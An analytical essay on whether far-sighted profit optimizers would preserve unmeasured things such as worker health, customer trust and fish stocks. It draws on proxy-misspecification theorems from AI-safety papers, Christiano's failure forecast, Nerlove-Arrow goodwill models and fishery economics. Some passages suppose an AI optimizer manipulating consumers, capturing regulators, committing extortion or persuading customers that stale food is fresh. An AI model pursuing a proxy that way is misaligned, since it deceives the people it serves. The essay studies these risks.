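# Would farsighted AI optimizers preserve worker health, customer trust and resource stocks?

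## Proxies that leave out part of what people want

Designers of AI systems seldom write down everything they want. They pick something a computer can count, such as profit, clicks or test scores, and build a system that searches for ways to raise it. Any system, human or artificial, that looks for the highest score it can reach is an *optimizer*, and a measurable goal it is given in place of everything people want is a *proxy*. An *unmeasured attribute* is anything people care about that the proxy leaves out. Much of the theory behind AI safety starts from the fear that a strong optimizer will reduce unmeasured attributes to very low levels for small gains on the proxy. A closely related and older idea in economics is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

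Neglecting something that a proxy leaves out often lowers the proxy itself later. A firm that ruins its workers' health has to replace them, a shop that cheats its customers loses them, and a fleet that empties a fishery has nothing left to catch. So perhaps an optimizer that looks far enough ahead would look after workers, customers and fish without anybody asking it to. The question is whether that is true, and for which attributes.

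A café owner might hand daily operations to a software manager whose only goal is profit. The owner also cares about the cooks' health and the regulars' trust, but neither appears in the accounts, so both are unmeasured attributes. The manager then finds a supplier of cheaper, slightly stale ingredients. Switching would raise this month's profit but drive away some regulars by next spring. How much that later loss affects the manager's choice depends on two properties of its goal.

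One is its *discount factor*, written γ, the weight it gives to a payoff one period later. At γ = 0.9 a year, 100 dollars of profit next year count as 90 dollars now, and 100 dollars ten years away count as about 35. At γ = 0.5, 100 dollars ten years away count as about ten cents. Economists often quote the *discount rate* r instead, where γ = 1/(1 + r), so γ = 0.9 means a rate of about 11 percent a year. A patient optimizer has γ near 1 and r near 0. The other property is the *planning horizon*, how far ahead results count toward the goal at all. If the owner scores the manager only on this calendar year's profit, the horizon ends on 31 December, and in December even a perfectly patient manager has no reason to consider next spring's results.

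### The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turns this fear into a theorem. In its model, a human (any designer) builds a robot (any AI system) to improve the world. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the human values. The human's true utility U(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises strictly with every attribute. Increasing any attribute therefore uses up more of the resource budget.

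The human cannot list all L attributes for the robot, since some are hard to measure and some do not come to mind. The robot therefore gets a proxy utility Ũ that depends on only J < L of them and strictly increases with each. The robot then moves the world continuously through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its method except that the proxy score eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is none.

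The running example is a system that recommends online content. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, true utility rises for a while, flattens and then drops.

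If every floor is zero and the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, the end point can be calculated by hand. The human's best state sets all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy's best state sets the two measured attributes at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. A platform that starts with 2 on each measured attribute and 6 on each of the others has a total of 16, so optimizing the proxy leaves the human worse off than at the start.

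Theorem 1 generalizes the pattern. If the optimization settles at some state s*, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimization has settled at s* and some unmeasured attribute k is above its lower bound.

1. Lower attribute k by an amount ε, small enough to stay above the floor. Because C rises with every attribute, C now falls, and the constraint has slack. The proxy does not depend on k, so the score stays exactly the same.
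2. Spend the slack. Because C is continuous, some measured attribute j can go up by a small amount δ without pushing C above 0. The new state is feasible.
3. The proxy rises strictly with j, so the new state scores higher than s*. But then s* was not the best feasible state for the proxy, and the optimization could not have settled there.

This is bad for the café, because any money still spent on the cooks' rest breaks could instead go to something whose benefits appear in the accounts.

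Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Theorem 1 unsurprising and point out that the final state may even be good, since gains in other attributes can make up for one at its floor. Theorem 2 does establish harm, but it needs a further condition, *compactness*. For any level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimizing an incomplete proxy will drive true utility down to any given level, however low, provided the floor of an unmeasured attribute is low enough. Where the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy does not cause this unlimited loss.

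Compactness roughly requires diminishing returns. Under some regularity assumptions, it holds if each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it takes, and eventually almost none. The robot's method doesn't matter, because the problem is where the process ends.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that a designer should not give a robot one fixed proxy and leave it unsupervised. A robot does only good if it holds every unmeasured attribute constant while raising a well-chosen proxy. It also does only good if it wastes no resources and its human keeps revising the proxy, in small enough steps, to cover the attributes that currently matter most. Both remedies add something from outside the proxy. The model does not allow for an optimizer that protects an unmeasured attribute in order to raise its score.

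### Neth's repair

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it does not guarantee any loss. Suppose there are two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y, floors at zero and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, which satisfies compactness. The best feasible state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, optimization drives x up to about 4.25 and y down to zero, for a total of about 4.25. Someone who began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, has lost, but someone who began at (2, 2), with a total of 4, has gained a little. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough, and here the floor at zero limits how much beauty can be lost.

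The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than some level, then the affordable states at least that good are all the affordable states. Because the condition ignores the floors, that set extends downward without limit and is not compact. For example, an S-shaped function can squash x + y into the interval between 0 and 1 while ranking all states exactly as before. Proxy optimization still ends in the corner with no beauty, but the condition no longer applies.

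Neth's replacement conditions concern the unmeasured attributes directly. *Minimal Balance* holds if at least one unmeasured attribute is above its floor in every feasible state where true utility is highest. Under Theorem 1, all the unmeasured attributes end up at their floors, so when Minimal Balance holds, an optimizer of the proxy never settles in the best feasible state. The condition fails if, for example, true utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy counts only y. The best state then has x at its floor, and the proxy is harmless.

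*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It holds when some unmeasured attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then leaves things worse than they started. In the happiness and beauty example, Actual Balance holds for somebody who starts at (3, 3), who loses, and fails for somebody who starts at (2, 2), who gains. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain by giving up a little significance per paper for many more papers, but if significance drops to nothing, no number of papers makes up for it.

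Actual Balance seems a reasonable assumption for workers' health or customers' trust, since few people would think a world with either at its minimum was better than the present one. But the condition concerns only how bad the minimum would be. The claim that an optimizer reaches the minimum comes from Theorem 1.

### What Theorem 1 takes for granted

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on its first step, in which lowering an unmeasured attribute frees resources. This always happens in the model because C rises with every attribute, so every attribute uses resources and none produces any. Workers' health, for example, costs money, but a healthier workforce produces nothing extra. The assumption may be close to true for beauty. For the health of a café's cooks, it holds over a day but fails over a year. The first step of the proof fails wherever lowering an attribute tightens the constraint instead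 of loosening it.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study more complete proxies, which rise with every attribute people care about and err only in how they trade one against another. For a bounded set of feasible states, they prove that optimizing some proxy of this kind drives true value down to a level η or lower exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, is worth η or less to people. They note that this proves bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

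Their example is a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and cooks, and whose goal has two attributes, meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but reduce satisfaction, and one admissible proxy is highest where the agent serves the most meals and satisfaction is zero. That point is possible only if diners keep coming however bad their last dinner was, so a restaurant that depends on returning customers could not reach it.

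Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write the state as a function of t and call t time, but t tracks how far the optimization has gone. The theorems, including Neth's long-run results, therefore describe what happens as optimization continues, not what happens in the distant future. The proxy score depends only on the state that the process has reached. The model doesn't add up profit over successive years, and no γ appears in it. A robot that takes a million steps toward the highest profit obtainable today is far into the model's long run, yet it has no foresight. Neth's sketch of the decline labels the horizontal axis "optimization power", which is a better label than time.

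Capability is also distinct from patience, since an agent at any level of capability could have a horizon of one week or fifty years. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward will bring about catastrophe, unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the proxy. An agent with sufficiently limited capability can use a modest proxy to improve on present performance.

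One could try to represent foresight in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model by counting each attribute separately at each date, so that the cooks' health this year and their health next year are two attributes. But for a given profit next year, better health this year can make a plan feasible that was not feasible before, which breaks the model's rule that C rises with every attribute. Both assumptions therefore depend on whether more of an unmeasured attribute can make more of a measured one feasible.

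### Profit as a proxy: Christiano and Hanson

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same fear for a whole economy in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over short periods from goals that are not. Whether Bob votes for Alice is easy to measure, so trial and error can find out how to persuade him, but it can't find out whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, because it can try an enormous number of strategies for any goal that can be scored.

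Police forces bring down reported crime, and companies deliver value to consumers as measured by profit. This works tolerably for a while, but for companies it eventually "mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". People fix the proxies as they break, until the system becomes too complex for them to do so. Fixing the proxies then also relies on trial and error, aimed at some other simple measure, "potentially over longer timescales".

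Christiano offers this as a forecast, without a model, and does not explain why a company that plans over decades would find theft more profitable than trade. His mechanism also differs from the one in Theorem 1, where the customers' interests decay because upkeep costs money. In Christiano's account, the optimizer acts on the customers themselves, so it keeps profiting after they stop benefiting.

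*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists five ways in which such a world could become permanent, and the first involves short horizons. Firms and governments chase profit or re-election, and any that hold back from using AI for these short-term goals fall behind. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy instead sees the danger in long-term planning. She argues that it is advantageous, so ambitious actors will build systems that are good at it, and those systems will eventually arrive at extremely malicious strategies.

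The economist Robin Hanson rejected Christiano's forecast. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* compares it with the economics of agency, the study of what goes wrong when one party pays another to act for it. Agents who know or do things the payer cannot see can earn extra, called an "agency rent", and the payer may get less than a perfect agent would deliver. Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in step with the value of the work, so people with more capable AI agents would lose more but also gain more. Christiano's forecast requires losses to grow faster than gains until people are far worse off than before, and Hanson knows of no support for that in the very large literature on agency.

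In the literature on agency, many factors make agency harder, including hidden information, noisy outcomes, agents who coordinate easily, and impatience on either side. Smarter agents are not among these factors, other things equal. The models typically assume a perfectly rational agent and still produce modest losses. For example, Hanson suspects that a rich twelve-year-old who needs somebody to manage a fortune does better as the available managers become more capable.

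Hanson's argument relies on models built for other cases. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that the models rarely include an agent more intelligent than the party it serves, that their results are brittle, and that agency rents measure only part of what people fear from AI. This weakens Hanson's inference from what is missing from the literature, but it is not evidence for Christiano's view.

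Impatience, though, is on Hanson's list, and it points to the objection that the theorems do not settle. An attribute *competes* with the proxy if more of it lowers the proxy, and *complements* the proxy if more of it raises it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every unmeasured attribute competes. The attributes people worry about often do both, at different times. Good ingredients lower the café's profit on the day but raise it over the year, because they build customer trust. Trust is a *stock*, a quantity that carries over from one period to the next and can be run down or built up by the manager. Worker health and fish populations are also stocks.

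A manager with a long horizon and a γ near 1 would *internalize* the damage, meaning it would take the lost regulars into account because their absence lowers its own later score. It would keep the ingredients fresh for profit alone. This is *instrumental preservation*, and to customers it might look exactly like the work of a human manager who was fond of them.

On this view, the neglect in the theorems, and perhaps the extortion in Christiano's forecast, comes from shortsightedness, not from optimization itself. A more patient optimizer of the same proxy would take good care of many of the things the proxy omits. The argument holds for a particular attribute only if maintaining it brings in more than it costs, the return comes soon enough for the optimizer to count it, and the optimizer has no cheaper way to make the same profit, such as hiring another cook or persuading the regulars that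 the ingredients are fresh.

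## How a long horizon gives an unmeasured attribute a value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no later date at which neglecting an unmeasured attribute could lower the optimizer's score. The simplest way to add one is with a single decision that raises the score at first and lowers it later.

Suppose the café's supplier has one cheap lot of stale ingredients, enough for a year. Buying it saves the café 5,000 dollars but permanently drives away regulars who would have brought in 2,000 dollars of profit in every later year. Let G be the one-time gain from running down an attribute, here the regulars' trust, and L the loss in every later period. In hundreds of dollars, G is 50 and L is 20.

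### Preserve or run down

A loss of L next year counts as γL today, a loss the year after counts as γ²L, and so on. The series γ + γ² + γ³ + … adds up to γ/(1 − γ), so the manager does at least as well by refusing the lot when

G ≤ γL/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in γ gives the threshold

γ ≥ G/(G + L).

With G = 50 and L = 20, the threshold for γ is 50/70, or about 0.714. At γ = 0.9 the lost business counts as 180 against a gain of 50, so the manager refuses. At γ = 0.5 it counts as only 20, so the manager buys.

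In terms of the discount rate, the condition is r ≤ L/G. Refusing the lot is like an investment that costs 50 now and pays 20 a year, a return of 40 percent, so the manager refuses the lot if its discount rate is 40 percent or lower. That takes little patience, but the manager needs more as L shrinks. If the regulars who leave would have brought in only 5 a year, the threshold discount factor rises to 0.909, a discount rate of 10 percent. At L = 1 it is 0.980, a rate of about 2 percent.

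At L = 0, no amount of patience makes the manager protect the attribute. The café's kitchen fan might keep awake some neighbours who never buy coffee. A quieter fan would cost 50 and bring in nothing in later years, so the manager leaves the noisy fan running even if it gives every future year the same weight as this one.

The threshold also depends on when the losses start. If the regulars took five years to realise what they had been eating, the manager would count no loss for the first four years and a loss of L in each year from the fifth on. The threshold would rise from 0.714 to about 0.84, and a manager with γ = 0.8 would switch from refusing the lot to buying it.

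Regulars also move away for reasons unrelated to the food. If a tenth of them would have left each year anyway, the yearly loss from driving them all off shrinks by a tenth each year. Its present value is then L/(r + 0.1), and the manager refuses the lot only if r + 0.1 ≤ L/G. The highest discount rate at which it preserves trust drops from 40 to 30 percent. The natural decay of an attribute therefore has the same effect on the decision as a higher discount rate.

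Suppose that instead of scoring the manager indefinitely, the owner will stop after a known year, and that the manager is perfectly patient until then (γ = 1). If the supplier makes the offer only once, the manager compares 50 with 20 for each later year that will be scored. It refuses the offer, and so preserves the unmeasured attribute, only if at least three such years remain, because three years total 60 and two total only 40.

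The result is different if the supplier will sell the lot in whichever year the manager chooses. Waiting a year then keeps the 20 and only postpones the 50. A perfectly patient manager therefore buys in the last year, when there are no later years in which to lose anything. With discounting, waiting one more year costs (1 − γ)G and saves γL, so waiting pays exactly when γ ≥ G/(G + L), the same threshold as before. An impatient manager would buy in the first year, while a patient one with an end date would serve fresh food until the final year and then serve stale food.

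### How much the optimizer keeps

Trust is rarely all or nothing. A manager can usually choose to keep a little more or a little less of it, so the next question is how much. Let x be the stock of trust, measured by what it costs to build: one unit costs one dollar. Each year the café earns f(x) before upkeep, the manager spends an amount m on upkeep, and a fraction δ of the stock wears away. Next year's stock is therefore

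(1 − δ)x + m,

and the manager chooses m each year to maximize the discounted sum of f(x) − m.

The economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow posed this problem in 1962 for a firm that builds customers' goodwill by advertising. Artzrouni and Cassagnard (2010), in *The Discrete Nerlove-Arrow Model*, solve the version in which time is divided into separate periods. They point out that instead of goodwill, the stock can equally be a person's skills, a population's health or a set of durable goods for rent.

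The manager has to choose a whole path of spending, not one number. Dorfman (1969), in *Interpretación económica de la teoría del control óptimo*, shows how to reduce the path to a series of single choices. Each choice changes both the profit of the moment and the capital stock available afterwards. Dorfman therefore splits the total into the profit from a short first interval and the best total attainable from the stock that remains at the end of it. Today's decision affects the second part only through that remaining stock, so to weigh the future, the manager needs to know only how much the best attainable total rises with one more unit of stock. Economists call this number the *shadow price* of the stock. Nobody charges this price, and it can be positive for something that the proxy doesn't measure.

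The level at which the manager holds the stock steady follows from a small change of plan.

1. The manager spends one extra dollar on upkeep this year, and this year's profit falls by one dollar.
2. Next year the stock is one unit larger, and earnings rise by f′(x), the extra yearly earnings from one more unit.
3. Of that unit, 1 − δ survives the year. The manager can cut next year's upkeep by 1 − δ and be back on its old path.

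One dollar thus returns f′(x) + 1 − δ dollars a year later. The manager wants that return to be at least 1 + r. If it is higher, the manager builds the stock up, which lowers f′(x) because each further unit earns less than the one before. If it is lower, the manager lets the stock wear down. It stops adjusting when

f′(x) = r + δ.

The stale ingredients example leads to the same condition. Skipping a dollar of upkeep saves G = 1 once and causes a loss that starts at L = f′(x) a year and fades at the rate δ.

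Take f(x) = 10√x and δ = 0.1. Then f′(x) = 5/√x, and the steady stock is (5/(r + δ))².

| Discount rate r | Discount factor γ | Stock kept | Yearly upkeep | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 69 | 7 | 76 |
| 0.05 | 0.952 | 1,111 | 111 | 222 |
| 0 | 1 | 2,500 | 250 | 250 |

At r = 0 an endless stream of profits has no finite total, so the last row gives the level with the highest average yearly profit. All three managers have the same goal and face the same customers, yet the most patient one keeps 36 times as much trust as the least patient.

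The difference comes from the shadow price, which is the present value of the future earnings that one more dollar of upkeep adds. If the stock stays near x, the shadow price is about f′(x)/(r + δ). Suppose a new manager inherits a stock of 400, where one more unit earns 25 cents a year. At r = 0.05, a dollar of upkeep adds about 1.67 dollars, so the manager builds the stock up. At r = 0.5, it adds about 42 cents, so the manager lets trust wear away.

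The square-root curve favors the argument because its first units of trust earn such large returns that any optimizer keeps some. Suppose the café instead earns 200x/(1,000 + x), so that the first unit adds only 20 cents a year. With δ still at 0.1, the manager keeps about 414 units at r = 0, about 155 at r = 0.05, and none at r = 0.1 or more. Artzrouni and Cassagnard give the general rule: if the first unit earns less than (r + δ) times its price, the best plan is to spend nothing and let the stock decay. Complementarity therefore doesn't protect an attribute unless the first unit earns enough to cover both impatience and wear.

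An end date does more damage here than in the choice about stale ingredients. When the horizon is long enough, the best plan moves the stock to its steady level as fast as possible, holds it there, and stops spending before the end. In an example from Artzrouni and Cassagnard, the stock starts at 3, the horizon is eight periods, and 30 percent of the stock wears away each period. The optimizer raises the stock to 7.66 at once, holds it there for four periods, and lets it fall to 6.36. It then buys nothing more, and the stock ends at about 3.1.

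For the café with the square-root curve, their formulas imply that a perfectly patient manager with a known closing date spends nothing on trust in the last thirteen years. The stock falls from 2,500 to about 660 by the final year. Neglect starts this early because upkeep pays back slowly. At a stock of 2,500, one more dollar earns only ten cents a year, and less as the trust it bought wears away. At r = 0.05, the neglect lasts eleven years. The less patient manager holds a smaller stock, so each dollar of upkeep earns more per year and pays for itself sooner.

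The owner could remove this incentive by crediting the manager, at closing, with what the remaining trust would cost to rebuild. But that requires measuring trust, which the owner left out of the goal because it was hard to measure.

### How much people want

So far, trust has had value only through the money it brings in. Suppose people also value it for its own sake, at 0.05 dollars per unit per year, because regulars like having a place they can rely on. At r = 0, the best stock for people then satisfies f′(x) + 0.05 = δ, so 5/√x = 0.05 and x = 10,000.

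The perfectly patient manager stops at 2,500 rather than 10,000. At 10,000 the café would earn 1,000 a year and spend all of it on upkeep, so patience alone would never lead a profit maximizer there.

Neth suggests two ways to measure such a shortfall. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. If we count both profit and the direct worth of trust, the best state for people is worth 500 a year and the manager's choice is worth 375, so the ideal loss is 125. *Actual proxy loss* compares the manager's choice with the starting point. A neglected café that starts with 1,111 units, worth about 278 a year, gains about 97 a year when a patient manager takes over. A well-loved café that starts with 5,000 units, worth about 457 a year, loses about 82 a year under the same manager.

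More patience does not close the gap. As r falls toward zero, the manager's stock approaches a limit of 2,500. If people discount the future at the same rate as the manager, more patience widens the gap in this example, because the stock people want grows faster than the stock the manager keeps. At r = 0.5, people want 83 units and the manager keeps 69. At r = 0.05, they want 2,500 and it keeps 1,111. The direct value of 0.05 is small compared with r + δ = 0.6 at r = 0.5, but it is half of r + δ when r is zero.

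A moderate improvement, however, would reduce profit only slightly. With 3,000 units in place of 2,500, yearly profit falls from 250 to about 247.7, while the direct worth of trust rises by 25. Similarly, in Artzrouni and Cassagnard's eight-period example, spending 30 percent more than the optimum in every period still achieved 99.1 percent of the best payoff. An owner could therefore order a good deal of extra care for little lost profit, but the manager has no reason to provide it unasked, because it would still lower profit.

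### Back to Theorem 1

In the café, sustained yearly profit is 10√x − 0.1x, where x is trust, so profit rises with trust up to 2,500 units and then falls. Theorem 1, which says that every unmeasured attribute ends at its lower bound, does not allow for a relationship of this shape. The two-attribute case shows why. Let s_j be the attribute that the proxy counts and s_k the one it leaves out, both with a lower bound of zero.

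Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a sum of squares as the constraint in their own example. With two attributes and a smaller budget it could be s_j² + s_k² ≤ 25, a quarter circle of radius 5. The optimizer goes to s_j = 5 and s_k = 0, while people who value both attributes equally want about 3.5 of each. Now move the centre of the circle up by 3, so that the constraint is

s_j² + (s_k − 3)² ≤ 25.

The highest feasible s_j is still 5, but the optimizer can reach it only at s_k = 3. At s_k = 0, the highest feasible s_j is 4. The optimizer therefore stops at (5, 3), well above the floor. The original circle is like the café as a manager with a one-year horizon sees it, since every dollar spent on trust is a dollar less profit this year. The shifted circle is closer to what a patient manager faces. Foresight changes the set of results the optimizer can reach but leaves the proxy unchanged.

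The proof of Theorem 1 begins by lowering s_k by a small amount ε to free resources. This step fails at (5, 3) under the shifted constraint, because lowering s_k by ε raises the constraint function from 0 to ε². The new state is infeasible, so the optimizer has no slack to increase s_j.

The proof still works when s_k is above 3. Starting from s_j = 4 and s_k = 6, lowering s_k to 5 lets s_j rise to about 4.6, and the optimizer keeps lowering s_k until it reaches 3. Below 3, raising s_k frees resources. Starting from s_j = 4 and s_k = 0, raising s_k to 1 lets s_j rise to about 4.6. As the theorem says, the optimizer takes from the unmeasured attribute whenever this frees resources, but the theorem assumes that this always frees resources, which is true only when s_k is above 3.

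The best feasible state for people who value both attributes equally has s_k at about 6.5 and s_j at about 3.5. It totals about 10.1, compared with 8 for the optimizer's state. This shortfall does not depend on the equal weights. At the optimizer's state, where s_k is 3 and s_j is 5, raising s_k to 3.5 lowers s_j by only 0.025, because the circle is flat there. Even people who value s_k for its own sake only a tenth as much as s_j therefore want it at about 3.5. The optimizer's level of s_k could match the level people want only if the constraint had a sharp corner at the optimizer's state, so that raising s_k any further would reduce s_j sharply.

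So complementarity sets a minimum level for the attribute, usually below the level people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use *sensitivity* to measure how much people could gain from exceeding this minimum. It is the gain in true utility from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. At s_k = 3.5 on the edge of the circle, the sensitivity of s_k is about ten times that of s_j. The optimizer stops raising s_k at the point where people would gain most from more of it.

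The floor also weakens the case against ever optimizing a proxy. Somebody who starts at (4, 3) has a total of 7 and satisfies Neth's Actual Balance condition, because no feasible state with s_k = 0 totals more than 4. Neth's argument then implies that optimizing the proxy will lower the total, but the optimizer moves to (5, 3) and raises it to 8. The condition is as reasonable as before, but the prediction fails because it relies on Theorem 1 to show that s_k falls to zero, and here s_k stays at 3.

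The shifted constraint also limits the harm from a proxy that counts both attributes but weights them badly. By the result of Cross and colleagues, such a proxy can leave people no worse off than the worst state on the Pareto frontier. For people who value both attributes equally, that state is worth 5 on the original quarter circle and 8 on the shifted one. Leaving s_k out altogether also ends at 8, so in this example it does no more harm than the worst possible weighting.

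The café example uses assumed numbers, and they can be very different in other cases. Fish multiply without any spending on upkeep, so the calculation for a fishery must include their growth rate as well as r. An employer that can replace an exhausted worker cheaply loses little by exhausting one, and a shop whose customers never discover the stale ingredients may lose nothing. We can't tell from a threshold of 0.714 whether an optimizer would preserve an attribute unless we also know its discount factor and how far its horizon reaches. Waiting is less valuable when a rival might take the same fish or customers next year. For some attributes L is zero from the start, and for others a capable manager may find a cheap way to lower L and then run the attribute down.

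## Resource stocks: growth rate against discount rate

Unlike the café's customer trust, a stock of fish needs no paid upkeep. A fishery's owner preserves the stock by catching less, which costs whatever the extra catch would have sold for. Suppose one owner has sole fishing rights to a lake and cares only about profit. The fish left in the water are then the unmeasured attribute.

### The owner's rule

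The standard model of a population with limited food and space is *logistic growth*. Let x be the stock in tonnes, K the largest stock the lake can support, and g the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. The stock then grows each year by

F(x) = gx(1 − x/K).

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use this formula to simulate fisheries and say it is widely used in the field. A small stock grows slowly because few fish are breeding, and a stock near K grows slowly because the lake is crowded. Growth is largest when the stock is half of K. Biologists call this largest growth the *maximum sustainable yield*, because it is the most the owner can catch every year without shrinking the stock. If K is 1,000 tonnes and g is 0.8, the stock grows by 72 tonnes a year at 100 tonnes, 200 at 500, and 72 at 900.

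An owner who wanted the largest steady catch would therefore keep 500 tonnes. An owner who discounts the future keeps less. The same kind of small change of plan that we used for the café's trust shows why. If fish sell at a constant price and cost nothing to catch, an owner who leaves one more tonne in the lake gives up the price of that tonne this year. Next year the owner can catch that tonne plus the growth it adds, F′(x), and return to the old plan.

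A tonne left in the lake therefore earns a return of F′(x). As with trust, the owner adjusts the stock until the return matches the discount rate. The stock settles where F′(x) = r, the level at which the shadow price of a tonne in the lake equals its market price. For logistic growth F′(x) = g(1 − 2x/K), so the owner keeps

x = (K/2)(1 − r/g).

The table gives the stock that an owner keeps, out of a capacity of 1,000 tonnes, for a fast-growing species and a slow-growing one.

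| Discount rate r | Stock kept at g = 0.8 | Stock kept at g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 494 | 400 |
| 0.04 | 475 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 438 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 0 |

At a discount rate of 10 percent, the owner of the fast-growing species keeps the stock at about 44 percent of capacity and catches 197 tonnes a year, close to the maximum of 200. The owner of the slow-growing species catches every fish, because even a small, uncrowded population would grow by only 5 percent a year, half the discount rate.

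In this simple case, a species can therefore survive a profit-maximizing owner only if g is greater than r, the same threshold as for the stale ingredients. Selling the last tonne gains G = 1 and gives up L = g in every later year, so the owner keeps it only if γ is above 1/(1 + g), which is about 0.56 for the fast-growing species and 0.95 for the slow one.

In this case, the stock never rises above half of capacity, however patient the owner is. People who like to see a full lake, or who simply want the fish to exist, would want a larger stock. *The economics of species extinction*, a 2023 review by Fraser, Roberts and Brock, describes models that add such *existence values* to the owner's rule and so make extinction less likely. But a profit-seeking owner has no reason to count these values unless somebody pays for them, as tourists sometimes do.

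### Clark's whales

The mathematician Colin Clark concluded in two articles, including *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), that wiping out a stock of animals can be the most profitable plan even for a single owner. Until then, economists had mostly blamed overfishing on open access, where nobody owns the stock and each boat takes what it can before the others do.

The blue whale became the standard example. The round numbers here are illustrative, not Clark's estimates. Suppose an ocean can support 200,000 whales, g is 0.05, and each whale sells for 10,000 dollars and costs nothing to catch. The stock is 100,000, the level at which it grows fastest. A company that owned all the whales could catch 2,500 a year forever and earn 25 million dollars a year. It could also kill all 100,000 at once, bank a billion dollars, and earn 100 million a year in interest at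 10 percent.

At an interest rate of 4 percent, a whaling company that killed all 100,000 whales and invested the proceeds would earn 40 million a year. It would earn slightly more by keeping 20,000 whales. Interest from the other 80,000 would bring in 32 million and a steady catch of 900 whales a year would bring in 9 million, for a total of 41 million. The company would keep all 100,000 only at a discount rate of zero.

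The science writer Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on the meetings of the International Whaling Commission, at first could not understand why whalers had nearly destroyed their own source of income. In *The price of whales*, he credits Clark's papers and the fisheries scientist Sidney Holt with the explanation that money multiplies faster than whales. He concludes that the disasters of whaling history were "entirely rational responses to the motive of maximising profits".

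That may be right, but the history of whaling cannot confirm it. Clark's result concerns an owner with no rivals, but several nations hunted the same whales. Each had a reason to hurry even at a discount rate of zero.

### How the cost of hunting can save a species

The analysis so far has assumed that a whale costs the same to catch however few remain. In most hunting, the cost per animal rises as animals become scarce. Gupta and colleagues make the catch proportional to effort multiplied by the stock, so halving the stock halves the catch from a day's fishing. The cost of catching a tonne is then c(x) = C/x, where x is the stock and C is a constant.

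A tonne left in the lake now has a second benefit, because it makes next year's catch cheaper. If p is the price of a tonne, the owner's rule in continuous time becomes

F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = r.

The slope c′(x) is negative, so the second term adds to the return. This term is the yearly saving on a catch of F(x), divided by the profit the owner gave up by leaving the tonne in the water.

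Suppose fishing stops being profitable at a stock of 100 tonnes, where the cost of catching a tonne equals its price. With r = 0.1, the owner of the slow-growing species now keeps about 163 tonnes, up from none. The owner of the fast-growing species keeps 500, up from 438. At a discount rate of zero, the owner of the fast-growing species would keep 550, above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

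In his other 1973 article, *The Economics of Overexploitation*, Clark allowed for these costs. In his model, the sole owner drives the species to extinction whenever even the last animal sells for more than it costs to catch and the discount rate is more than twice the maximum growth rate, g. Growth of the stock contributes at most g to the return on leaving an animal alive, and savings in catching costs add at most another g. The limit on the savings follows from two facts. F(x) is never more than gx, and if the cost of catching an animal falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the stock grows, x multiplied by the steepness of the cost curve is never more than c(0) − c(x), which is less than p − c(x) because c(0) is below p. The total return is therefore never more than 2g.

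The result therefore depends on whether it pays to catch the last animal. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, Sinn (1982) criticised a well-known article by Smith that found extinction optimal for any species that grows slowly enough. Sinn traced this finding to special assumptions about harvesting technology, which contradicted a basic postulate of H. Scott Gordon's founding article of fisheries economics. With Gordon's postulate restored and everything else unchanged, even a very slow-growing species should survive. Sinn also pointed out that Clark, unlike Smith, had stressed the further conditions that extinction requires.

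Evidence from real extinctions mostly agrees with Sinn. According to Fraser and colleagues, many researchers doubt that hunting alone drives a species extinct, because the last animals cost more to find than they are worth and most extinctions combine hunting with other pressures such as habitat loss. They cite a model in which government bounties alone were unlikely to have caused the extinction of the thylacine, a marsupial predator in Tasmania. Campaigns to eradicate invasive species also often fail, even though they don't need to make a profit.

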